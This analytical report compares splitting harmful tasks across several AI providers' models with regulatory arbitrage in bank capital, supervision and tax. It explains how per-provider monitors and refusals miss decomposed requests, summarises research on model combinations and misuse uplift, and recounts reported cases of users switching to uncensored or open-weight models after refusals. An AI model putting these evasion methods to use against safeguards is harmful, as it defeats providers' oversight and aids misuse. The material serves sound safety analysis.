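# Splitting Harmful Tasks Across AI Models: A Comparison with Regulatory Arbitrage

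## AI safeguards, split tasks and regulatory arbitrage: the basic ideas

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer AI models to the public, set policies on their use, and run safeguards to enforce those policies. Splitting a harmful task means dividing it into requests that each look permissible and then combining the answers. If the requests go to models from several companies, each company receives only a step that it would allow. Regulatory arbitrage, a term from law and finance, is similar in that a firm arranges its activity to avoid a costly rule while keeping the substance of the activity much the same.

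Regulators and AI companies both apply rules to one part of an activity at a time. A bank supervisor looks at one bank, a tax office at one transaction, and an AI company at one request or one customer. A rule may be sound for every part and still miss a harm that arises only when the parts are combined. Even if the rule prohibits the combination, that prohibition goes unenforced when nobody examines the parts together.

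### What each safeguard can see

In this report, a provider is a company that offers an AI model to users and sets the policy on its use. Providers enforce their policies in layers, which differ mainly in how much information they use.

The innermost layer is the model's own training. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still allowing neutral questions asked for historical, educational or preventive reasons. Whether a model refuses depends on what is in the conversation. It cannot check who the user is or why they are asking, so a user's own account of themselves may carry more weight than it deserves. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 model accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than its Opus 5 does. *Towards a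 Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this layer brittle and focuses on the next one.

That next layer is the monitor, a separate system that reads the traffic between user and model and can block it. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by three choices: which part of the exchange it reads, how often it scores that part, and how it computes the score. The monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a chosen threshold. For split tasks, the first choice matters most. A stateless monitor scores only the current request or conversation, while a stateful monitor also uses earlier requests, from one account or many. A stateful monitor may therefore detect that harmless-looking requests add up to a harmful task.

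A flag does not always lead to a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "fallback" in which the system switches to a less capable model when the safeguard on Claude Fable 5 reacts to a biology question. At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged accounts and conversations, looking at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behavior over time. The company says it does this because automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent.

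The outermost layer is account enforcement. OpenAI may disable an account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop that user from opening new ones. It bases the penalty on the severity of the violation and any past or repeat ones, and users can appeal. It notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Account enforcement can draw on a longer history of use than the other two layers. This is useful because, according to OpenAI, a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more concerning.

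Even so, these layers draw only on each company's own records. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can use them to learn what the same person asked the other company's chatbot an hour earlier.

### Why policies differ, and where there is no policy to enforce

Providers set different limits on their models, often for good reasons, such as differences in capability. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets Californian and European rules on advanced AI, OpenAI commits to matching its safety measures to what a model can do and how it is released. The framework sorts models into tiers. In cybersecurity, the lowest tier includes models whose help is no better than publicly available resources. The highest includes models that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. It would make little sense to guard both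 equally. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity, in September 2026. Two models from the same company can therefore treat the same question differently.

Providers also have to decide how much risk to accept. Under its framework, OpenAI may deploy a model if the risk that remains after all safeguards is within acceptable levels, and it says that deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is partly a holistic judgment. Two careful companies could therefore reach different conclusions from the same test results. The framework covers only severe risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Providers have more room to write their own rules for misuse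 on a smaller scale. Strict rules turn away honest customers, and providers may differ in how much weight they give to that.

Open-weight models are models whose files anyone can download and run. A downloaded copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, at least until someone retrains it, but it runs without the developer's monitors and account records, which are on servers the copy does not need to contact. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can add its own monitors, as any other provider can. But when people run the model on their own machines, nobody else reads their requests, there is no account to ban, and nobody is in a position to notice if they breach any terms of use that came with the files.

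### Decomposition attacks

The technical name for splitting a harmful task in this way is a decomposition attack. Pramod and colleagues define it formally. Let h be a harmful goal, and let a user divide it into k requests, q₁ to qₖ. The division is a decomposition attack if

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, while qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The symbol ⊨ here means "is enough to accomplish". The requests together achieve the harmful goal, but no single request does. The 582 harmful tasks that the researchers took from an earlier dataset had three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven.

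In practice, the attack also requires each request to pass the safeguards it meets. A request can fall far short of the goal and still break a provider's policy, in which case an ordinary refusal stops it. Pramod and colleagues therefore consider an adversary who looks for requests that a monitor will not flag individually.

They define the attack for a user facing a single AI system. Their definition extends naturally to several providers, where the defender's position is worse in two ways. First, each request has to satisfy only the policy of the provider that receives it, so the attacker can use anything that at least one policy permits. Second, no provider sees the full list of requests. Let Sⱼ be the requests that reach provider j. Even a stateful monitor with perfect memory can assess only Sⱼ. Those requests may look odd, but if they are not enough to accomplish h, the monitor is in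 much the same position as a stateless monitor that reads a single request.

Unlike a jailbreak, a decomposition attack can succeed even when every safeguard works as its designers intended. In a jailbreak, the user seeks forbidden content directly and tries to make the model supply it despite its policy, so success means that a safeguard has failed. Training a model to resist jailbreaks therefore does little about split tasks, though an attacker could combine the two methods.

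Dual use makes it hard for providers to forbid the individual steps, because harmless users make the same requests for their own reasons. Nurses, students and worried patients all ask about disease, for example. When Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Fable 5 in August 2026, it said that users would see far fewer fallbacks when interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology, which implies that the earlier version had been catching such everyday questions. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Even with the earlier filters, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, according to an early company figure quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The same article nonetheless calls the filters quite sensitive and says they might frustrate users.

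When misuse is rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 belongs to a harmful task, and that a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations (its false positive rate). The monitor then raises about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful conversation it could catch. These figures are invented, but Pramod and colleagues also take misuse to be rare in real traffic, and their benchmark allows false positive rates of up to 10%. Splitting a task makes harmful use harder to detect, because each step looks more like ordinary traffic than the whole task would. At the extreme, a request that is equally common among harmful and harmless users gives no information about which kind of user sent it, so any evidence has to come from the other requests or from knowledge about the person.

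### Regulatory arbitrage and its two forms

The legal term, regulatory arbitrage, is less clearly defined than the technical one. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces it to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation and finds little agreement on what it now covers. Murray objects to using it for every kind of legal avoidance, partly because such broad use encourages the belief that all regulation is futile. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, suggests that technical definitions may matter less than the general notion of circumvention. Murray's caution suits a comparison with AI better, because if the term covered every way around a rule, split tasks would count as regulatory arbitrage by definition and the comparison would be uninformative.

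The literature relies mainly on two definitions of regulatory arbitrage. The law professor Frank Partnoy defined it in 1997, and again in *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019), as financial transactions designed specifically to reduce costs or capture profits that differences between laws create. Victor Fleischer's article *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) defines it as exploiting "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment", according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010). The parties restructure the deal to lower its regulatory cost without unduly altering its economics. Partnoy's definition concerns differences between rules, while Fleischer's concerns the gap between a rule and what it governs. Lawyers generally treat the practice as lawful avoidance rather than illegal evasion, although Partnoy now argues that scholars should stop describing it as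 "perfectly legal".

Regulatory arbitrage takes two forms. In one, a firm chooses a lenient regime. Pollman relates Fleischer's example of a company that would be best governed under Delaware corporate law but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, without changing its business.

In the other form, the firm stays under the same regime and restructures the transaction. Minto, Prinz and Wulff (2021), in *A Risk Characterization of Regulatory Arbitrage in Financial Markets*, quote Fleischer's example of an investor who wants the cash flow from an asset. The investor could own the asset, lease it for a long period, or sign a forward contract, an agreement to buy it later at a set price. They could also buy a call option, which gives them the right to buy the asset, and sell a put option, which obliges them to buy it if the other side chooses to sell. The investor may be more or less indifferent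 among the four. If the law treats them differently, the investor can pick the one with the lightest burden.

Riles (2014), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, calls the two forms jurisdictional and categorical arbitrage. These labels do not match Fleischer's exactly. Minto and colleagues note that one country's laws can classify the same instrument as debt for tax purposes and as equity for bank regulation. In that case a firm exploits two regimes without crossing a border.

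Either way, Riles argues, an opportunity requires products similar enough that one can substitute for the other, and a reasonably stable difference in their legal treatment. The gain must also exceed the cost of the maneuver. Partnoy adds that trading cannot close the resulting price gap, which lasts until a political process changes the rule. Suppose that a bank holds a share worth $100, and that the capital it must set aside costs it another 1%, for a total of $101. A derivative with the same payoff but half the capital charge costs $100.50. If the 50 cents were an ordinary price difference, traders would buy the derivative and sell the share until the gap closed. Here the gap remains, because the rule imposes different charges however much they trade. Similarly, people can exploit a gap between two AI providers' policies any number of times without narrowing it, and it closes when a provider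 changes its policy.

### Both forms at once

A firm can use both forms together. Riles describes an offshore company that sells American investors the same services as an investment bank. International rules require banks to hold capital as a cushion against failure. The company avoids this requirement and its cost, both because it is offshore and because it does not meet the definition of a bank.

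Splitting a task across differently governed models also combines restructuring with a choice of regime. The user restructures the task by dividing it into pieces that no rule forbids, while keeping the same goal. The user chooses a regime by sending each piece to a model whose policy allows it. An open-weight model on a private machine is a regime without a supervisor. Users can also do either step alone. If they divide the task but send every request to one provider, that provider could in principle use a stateful monitor to read the whole series. Taking the undivided task to the most permissive model works only if that model is also capable enough. When a user does both, no provider receives the whole series, and no single model has to be both permissive and capable.

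Pollman points out that arbitrage is easier when a firm can choose laws one at a time than when laws come in bundles. The company that wanted Bermuda's taxes had to give up Delaware's corporate law. Users of AI models face very little bundling, because they can choose a provider for each request without giving up the others.

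## Three cases of regulatory arbitrage in banking and tax

Banks have less freedom to choose their rules than users of AI models do, because a banking license comes with a set of duties. Before 2007, many large banks kept their licenses but held assets under a much lighter rule by putting the assets into separate companies and guaranteeing those companies' debts. In a second case, some American bank supervisors apply the same rules more strictly than others. In a third, a company makes a cross-border payment that neither country taxes.

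### Bank loans in guaranteed vehicles

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, called capital. Capital absorbs the first losses when borrowers fail to repay. Before the financial crisis, a bank needed capital equal to about 8% of an ordinary loan. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so banks had a reason to hold as little capital as the rules allowed. One legitimate way to need less was to sell the loan, because the buyer then carried the risk.

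*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studies an arrangement that resembled a sale but left the risk with the bank. The bank set up a conduit, a company whose only purpose is to buy and hold financial assets. Some conduits bought the bank's own loans, some bought securities created by other institutions, and many bought both. The assets typically ran for three to five years. The conduit paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a form of debt that usually fell due within 30 days, and it repaid the old paper by selling new paper. The main buyers were money market funds, which want very safe investments and considered the paper safe because the bank guaranteed it.

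The capital charge depended on the type of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank promised to pay off maturing paper whatever happened to the assets. Supervisors treated this like owning the loans and required the full 8 percent in capital. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank promised to pay only if the assets were not in default. Supervisors assumed this covered a temporary shortage of buyers for the paper, not bad loans, and for years they required no capital for it.

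Banks then wrote liquidity guarantees that still covered bad loans, by choosing a convenient definition of default. In a typical contract, rated assets were in default only after a downgrade below investment grade, and unrated assets only after the share of late payments had passed a set threshold. Both measures move slowly, and the commercial paper outstanding had a median maturity of 28 days, so an investor who heard bad news could almost always collect the full amount at maturity before the assets counted as in default.

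For a loan with the standard 8% charge, the required capital per 100 was as follows. The last row is for Basel II, a revision of the international capital rules that several European banks had adopted by 2007.

| Where the bank holds the loan | Capital required |
|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | 8 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | 8 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US, before July 2004 | 0 |
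| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US, from July 2004 | 0.8 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, most of Europe, before Basel II | 0 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, Europe, under Basel II's standard method | 1.6 |

In practice the totals for liquidity guarantees were slightly higher, because conduits typically also had a credit guarantee on 5–10% of their assets, which adds 0.4 to 0.8. The bank's risk was still almost the same in every row.

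Acharya and colleagues made a rough estimate of what the saving was worth. If shareholders want a return 5 percentage points above the rate on safe debt, holding 8 of capital per 100 of conduit assets costs the bank an extra 0.40 a year. The few banks that published figures earned about 0.10 a year per 100 of assets, so a conduit with full capital would have lost about 0.30 a year. On these numbers, the gap in the rules was the only business reason for banks to run conduits.

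American banks also had to pass a cruder test, which compared their capital with their total assets, regardless of risk. Conduits escaped this test only if accountants left them off the bank's balance sheet. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and after its collapse in 2001 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, reviewed the practice. In 2003 the board told banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets, except where outside investors had taken on the conduit's expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. Defaults had been rare, so the expected loss was tiny. Banks sold it to investors as special notes, worth about 0.1% of the conduit's assets by one estimate, and kept the risk of larger losses. Citibank restructured two large conduits to qualify for the exception and kept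 less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

In July 2004 four American banking agencies permanently allowed banks to leave conduit assets out of the risk-based capital calculation, even where the banks' accounts included them, and set the 10% charge on liquidity guarantees instead. In Europe, new accounting standards brought conduits onto banks' balance sheets, but most supervisors continued to ignore them when calculating capital.

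The market grew quickly after the American decision. Investors held about $650 billion of asset-backed commercial paper in January 2004 and $1.3 trillion in July 2007, more than the $940 billion of US Treasury bills then outstanding. At the start of 2007, commercial banks sponsored about 74% of the paper, and liquidity guarantees covered 61% of it.

Credit of all kinds was expanding in those years, so timing alone would be weak evidence that capital rules drove this growth. Acharya and colleagues studied 126 large American and European banks and found that those with less equity relative to total assets, which had the most to gain from a lower capital charge, sponsored more liquidity-guaranteed paper. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio of equity to assets was associated with a fall in conduit exposure equal to about 40% of the average. There was no such relationship for credit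 guarantees, which expose a bank to nearly the same risk but do not lower its capital requirement. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

Banks had to start honoring the guarantees in August 2007. On August 9, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the premium that conduits paid over the Federal Reserve's main interest rate to borrow overnight rose from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points. Many investors refused to buy new paper when their old paper matured, and by December the market had shrunk to $833 billion. The guarantees required banks to pay off the maturing paper at its full value and take the losses on the assets.

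Investors with a liquidity guarantee lost nothing. Outside investors as a whole, including those with weaker guarantees, lost an estimated $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. The sponsors lost an estimated $68 billion to $204 billion, of which commercial banks bore $51.5 billion to $154.4 billion. These ranges assume that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, because almost no sponsor published its losses. State Street, which did, lost about 23%. Some banks could not pay, and on August 17 the German bank Sachsen Landesbank became the first to need a bailout. It had avoided holding additional capital equal to about 80% of the capital it had. Requiring full capital would not have covered every loss of this kind, but Acharya and colleagues argue that it would most probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits.

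The authorities knew about the arrangement, and everything needed to understand it was available. Moody's, a rating agency, explained in a 2003 publication that a conduit let a bank finance its customers without "holding incremental regulatory capital", and the 2004 decision was public. Bank supervisors saw the guarantees and classed them by type. The accounting board saw the vehicles and asked who bore their expected loss. The money market funds saw short-term debt backed by a bank. But no rule measured the loan and the guarantee together. Nor did the charge on each bank depend on how many others had made the same promise, although a single shock could make all the promises fall due at once.

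### Supervisors who apply the same rules differently

Conduits relied on a difference between two rules. Banks can also benefit from a difference between two supervisors who enforce the same rule, and American banks have some choice of supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, supervises banks with national charters. A bank with a state charter is supervised by both its state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

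Ordinary data cannot easily show whether one supervisor is more lenient than another. If state-supervised banks receive better ratings, state supervisors may be more lenient, or sounder banks may prefer a state charter. A bank might also choose its supervisor with a particular risky plan in mind.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, solved this problem using the Riegle Act of 1994. The act led federal and state supervisors to take turns inspecting state-chartered banks, so that banks would not face both inspections in the same year. The supervisors alternate every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. The bank does not choose who comes next, and its financial condition does not affect the order. Over many turns, both supervisors therefore see the same bank in about the same average condition. If one consistently gives worse ratings, the difference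 comes from the supervisor.

Both use the same scale, known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A rating of 1 is best and 5 is worst. Ratings affect what a bank pays for deposit insurance, whether it can borrow from the Federal Reserve, and whether it may merge or open branches. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

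Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βFᵢₜ + εᵢₜ,

where Rᵢₜ is the rating of bank i in quarter t. The term αᵢ captures whatever is permanently different about that bank, δₜ captures conditions that affect all banks in that quarter, and εᵢₜ is the part left unexplained. Fᵢₜ is 1 if a federal supervisor led the inspection and 0 if a state supervisor did. The coefficient β is therefore the average difference that a federal supervisor makes at the same bank.

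Across 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010, federal supervisors gave ratings about a tenth of a point worse than state supervisors did (β = 0.095). This gap is about a third of the usual variation in one bank's rating over time. It is the gap we would see if roughly one federal inspection in ten gave a rating one point worse than a state inspection would, and the rest gave the same rating. The gap was widest for management (0.119), the component that leaves the most to the inspector's judgment, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057). Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades, while state supervisors made 55% of the upgrades. As a result, the average bank's rating worsened after a federal inspection and partly recovered after a state one.

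Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns under federal supervisors. Some of these changes began before the federal inspectors arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for the stricter visit. If so, the real gap in ratings is larger than the measured one.

State and FDIC staff inspect some larger banks together, which makes it less clear whose judgment the rating reflects. Agarwal and colleagues note that only one agency leads each joint inspection and assigns the rating. They also report the same results after excluding the FDIC-supervised banks large enough for joint inspections, so these inspections do not seem to explain the gap.

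The harm from leniency is harder to establish. States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay the government aid they received in the financial crisis. The FDIC also sold the assets of failed banks in those states at larger discounts. But no rotation assigned banks to states at random, so a weak state economy could explain both the lenient supervisors and the failing banks. Agarwal and colleagues find that state supervisors were most lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently out of concern for the local economy. Shortages of money and staff also contributed, but the researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation. In the 2014 published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, they write more cautiously that inconsistency "may adversely impact" the effectiveness of regulation, where the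 2013 draft had left out the "may".

Each supervisor in this case saw the entire bank and could read the other's inspection reports, but neither could tell from a single report whether the other was consistently stricter or more lenient. Supervision experts told the researchers that they had expected some inconsistency, but measuring it required 15 years of confidential ratings.

Because the rotation gives banks no choice, the study measures an opportunity for arbitrage and not how often banks take it. Banks do appear to respond to such differences, since Agarwal and colleagues find that the gap between federal and state strictness is related to which states banks enter or move to. They also cite the official inquiry into the financial crisis on the case of Countrywide, a large mortgage lender. The Comptroller's office had increased its scrutiny of Countrywide's property appraisals, and the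 Federal Reserve had criticized a type of adjustable-rate mortgage. In 2007 Countrywide became a thrift, a savings bank that specializes in home loans, which put it under a different federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The measured gap of a tenth of a point may not apply to Countrywide, which was far larger than the banks in the rotation, whose average assets in 1996 were under $200 million.

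The same office supervised Washington Mutual, a thrift with $300 billion in assets whose failure in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators blamed the failure largely on delayed action, which they traced to inconsistent oversight by the thrift office and the FDIC.

The insurance group AIG came under the thrift office too, because it owned a savings bank. State insurance departments supervised AIG's American insurance companies. Another unit, AIG Financial Products, sold derivatives that protected buyers against losses on mortgage securities, and the state departments did not regulate these as insurance. The thrift office supervised the whole group through its authority over the parent company. But its main experience was with savings banks and home loans, so it was poorly suited to supervising Financial Products, the part of the business that failed.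 In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion to prevent its collapse.

### A payment that neither country taxes

American authorities could have closed the gaps in their own bank supervision themselves, but in international tax each government controls only its own part of the rules.

Most countries tax interest and dividends differently. A company can usually deduct the interest it pays from its taxable profit, and the recipient pays tax on it as income. A company can't deduct dividends, because it pays them out of after-tax profit, and many countries exempt the recipient to avoid taxing the same profit twice. If both countries treat a payment the same way, the profit is normally taxed once. If the payer's country treats the payment as interest and the recipient's country treats it as a dividend, the payer gets the deduction and the recipient gets the exemption.

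The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates work on international tax rules, calls this a hybrid mismatch. Its *Neutralising the Effects of Hybrid Mismatch Arrangements* (2015) gives a simple example. A Co, in Country A, owns all of B Co, in Country B, and lends it money at a market rate. B Co must repay its ordinary creditors before A Co, and it can suspend payments to A Co if its finances become too weak. These terms make the loan somewhat like a share, whose owner also comes last and has no fixed right to be paid. Country B treats the arrangement as a loan, but Country A treats it as a share. Country A exempts dividends from a foreign company if the shareholder has held more than 10% of it for the previous year, as A Co has.

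The OECD gives figures for a close variant of this example. B Co has an income of 100, it pays 50 to A Co, and both countries tax companies at 30%. If Country A exempts the whole dividend, the results are as follows:

| How the two countries class the instrument | Tax in Country B | Tax in Country A | Left for the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as a loan | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Both as a share | 30 | 0 | 70 |
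| B as a loan, A as a share | 15 | 0 | 85 |

The two companies belong to the same group, so it matters little to their owner which one holds the money. The mismatch leaves the group 15 better off because the 50 that moved between the companies is untaxed. In the OECD's variant, Country A exempts only 90% of the dividend, so A Co pays 1.5 in tax and the group keeps 83.5.

The table also shows why, according to the OECD, it is often difficult to say which country has lost revenue. If the instrument is really a loan, Country A has lost the 15 it would have collected on the interest, but if it is really a share, Country B has lost 15 by allowing a deduction for a dividend. Since the instrument has features of both, each government can reasonably regard the loss as the other's. The OECD says such arrangements are widespread and substantially erode the tax base of the countries concerned.

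Country B's tax office saw a subsidiary paying interest to its lender, while Country A's saw a parent company receiving a dividend. Each office applied its own law correctly, and only the group had a reason to look at both tax returns together. Knowing about the other country's treatment would have changed nothing for either office unless its own law made that treatment relevant, as the linking rules recommended by the OECD would do.

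A payment can escape tax in both countries without being a hybrid mismatch. If B Co paid ordinary interest to a tax-exempt organization, B Co would deduct the interest and the recipient would owe no tax. The OECD excludes this case from its definition because the result depends on who receives the money, not on how the two countries classify the instrument. It also generally excludes tax differences that arise only because two countries value a payment differently, for example after exchange rates move. The definition does include arrangements that produce two deductions for one payment, which can happen when two countries each treat the same company as their own taxpayer.

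A group can also shift the loss to a country that has no part in the hybrid loan. Suppose that C Co, a member of the same group in Country C, takes out an ordinary loan from B Co, pays 50 in interest and deducts it in Country C. B Co has 50 in taxable income but deducts the 50 it pays to A Co, so it owes no tax on the interest. Country A exempts what A Co receives. The group has avoided tax in Country C, whose tax office could not discover this by inspecting C Co's loan, because both the loan and the interest are ordinary. The OECD calls this an imported mismatch and says it is fairly simple to arrange once the hybrid loan exists.

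### What the cases share and where they differ

In each case the legal treatment changed much more than the activity did. A bank faced nearly the same losses on a loan in a conduit as on a loan on its own books. B Co paid A Co the same 50 however the two countries classified it. In the rotation study, the same bank under the same rules received a worse rating because a different agency inspected it. The individual rules had sensible purposes. Exempting dividends prevents double taxation, and a promise to cover a brief shortage of buyers is less risky than a promise to cover bad loans.

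The cases differ in what the authorities lacked. Country C's tax office lacked information, since the hybrid loan was between two other countries. The agencies that regulated conduits had the information and chose a low charge anyway, so more information might have changed little. The bank supervisors had the information and a common set of rules, but no common standard for how strictly to apply them.

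The three cases also differ in whether the firm divided its activity. Banks that used conduits separated the ownership of a loan from the promise to cover its losses, and a corporate group that imports a mismatch spreads the arrangement over three countries. A bank that changes its charter moves its whole business to another supervisor. In Riles's terms, conduits are mainly categorical arbitrage and a change of charter is jurisdictional arbitrage. The hybrid loan combines the two, because it needs a specially designed instrument and a second country.

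Finally, the cases differ in who bore the losses. Banks that used conduits eventually bore most of their losses, although governments had to rescue some of these banks. Lenient supervision, if it does contribute to bank failures, also costs the deposit insurance fund and the other banks that pay into it. With a hybrid loan, the group keeps the tax it saves and the public treasuries bear the loss, so the group has no financial reason to stop until one of the countries changes its law.

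## Harmful tasks split across AI models: the evidence

Splitting a harmful task among models is worth the trouble only if the models together can do something that no available model would do alone. Researchers have tested this in experiments, but whether people split tasks this way in practice is harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from companies investigating their own users.

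### What models can do in combination

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can help with tasks such as hacking or making weapons, often without combining it with other models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) argue that testing models separately is inadequate. They compared single models with combinations on four kinds of harmful output: code with security flaws, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. The combinations produced these at much higher rates than either model did alone.

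Two models can each pass a safety test for different reasons. One can do the harmful task but refuses, while the other would comply but lacks the skill. Neither test measures what the first model could add to the second. Jones and colleagues conclude that a model can contribute to misuse without ever producing anything malicious, and that developers should also test models in combination.

The study first appeared in 2024, so the models it tested are now old and the rates it measured are a poor guide to current rates. The case against testing models only one at a time applies regardless of those rates, as long as some models are more capable and others more permissive.

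Any such test also needs a standard for when misuse has succeeded. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, distinguish two standards. The first, which researchers usually use to score jailbreaks, is whether the model produced a forbidden output. The second is how much closer the user has come to a forbidden answer, given what they can infer from all the model's replies together.

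Glukhov and colleagues turn this into a measure. Take a question whose correct answer the user should not learn. Let p be the probability that the user gives to that answer beforehand, and p′ the probability afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is then

L = p′ log(p′/p).

The ratio p′/p measures how much the user's belief has grown, and multiplying by p′ gives little weight to beliefs that remain weak. With natural logarithms, the leakage for a user who goes from 10% to 90% confidence is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98. A user who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% has also become nine times as confident, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because that user still has almost no idea of the answer. In the experiments, a second AI model stood in for the user.

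Pramod and colleagues define decomposition attacks so that each one either succeeds or fails. Leakage is a matter of degree, so a provider could in principle limit the total. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a provider that guarantees less leakage must also give harmless users less useful answers. The limit also has to apply to everything one person learns. If several providers each limit only their own answers, a person who uses all of them may learn more than any one provider would allow.

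### Misuse uplift

Much of what a model can tell a user is available elsewhere, so a harmful answer does not necessarily make the user more dangerous. What matters is how much the safeguarded model adds. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, call this misuse uplift. For a set of harmful tasks T, they define it as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

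Here r_attack is the share of the tasks that a user completes with the help of a capable, safeguarded model. The baseline, r_weak, is the share completed with only a weaker model that has no safeguards.

Suppose a user attempts 100 harmful tasks and completes 20 with the weaker model alone, but 55 with the safeguarded model as well. The uplift is 35 percentage points even if the safeguarded model refuses all 100 tasks when the user requests them directly, so a refusal rate does not measure uplift.

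Now suppose that someone releases a better model without safeguards. The user completes 50 tasks with that model alone and 70 when also using the safeguarded model. Uplift has fallen to 20 points, although the user completes more harmful tasks than before. Low uplift means that the safeguarded model makes little difference, but the user may still be able to complete many harmful tasks.

Brown and colleagues measured uplift on 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The weaker model did little better than guessing. Splitting the tasks produced substantial uplift with models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which refused nearly all the questions when asked directly. Splitting made the most difference with the models that refused the most questions.

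The researchers narrowed 4,800 candidate questions to 50, keeping only those that safeguarded models refused, that weaker models usually got wrong, and on which several capable models without strong safeguards agreed. This is a sensible way to look for uplift, since easy tasks can't show it. But it makes a large result more likely, and it doesn't establish how many of the tasks real attackers care about are like these. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than doing the laboratory work. Both sides of the comparison have also changed since GPT-5, because capable models and models without safeguards have both improved.

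### Reports from providers and security researchers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) listed the use of several models among its main trends. By then the company had reported more than 40 networks that broke its policies, and it said it was increasingly finding users who appeared to combine AI models. The examples are modest. An influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to help with phishing emails and malware, and researched how the Chinese model DeepSeek could automate more of the work. OpenAI could not confirm that the group then used DeepSeek this way.

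The same report describes a clearer case of splitting, but it involves only one provider. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests from accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals. The users then obtained pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and OpenAI believes they probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not check what happened to the code. It says a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it sees falls into the same gray zone, where a request to translate a text or modify code could be innocent or malicious.

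A refusal may also send the user elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

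The user also claimed that colleagues were running open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it is not known whether any model planned the campaign. The user said 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and they could have written a plan themselves. The campaign had little effect. The videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular meme on one art site had 108.

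Providers can't see what users do after moving to another company's model, but the users' own computers may keep a record. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) draws on prompt logs that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from hackers' machines. One Spanish-speaking hacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The model refused, so the hacker switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work quickly. In at least one attack, the hacker's AI agent copied the database of an app with more than 1,300 users. This is the only switch between models that the report describes in any detail.

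Talos also found hackers splitting risky work across sessions, and judged this effective at getting past safeguards. One group divided entire hacking campaigns among many AI agents, none of which had the full objective. The group broke into several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had refused. Results depended heavily on the hackers' skill. Novices could build malicious tools that worked to some extent but could not improve them, while experts built very effective ones.

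### Anthropic's cases from 2026

The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In at least six of them, the people responsible combined Claude with other companies' models or with models run on their own machines.

| Operation | How it combined models | Reported outcome |
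|---|---|---|
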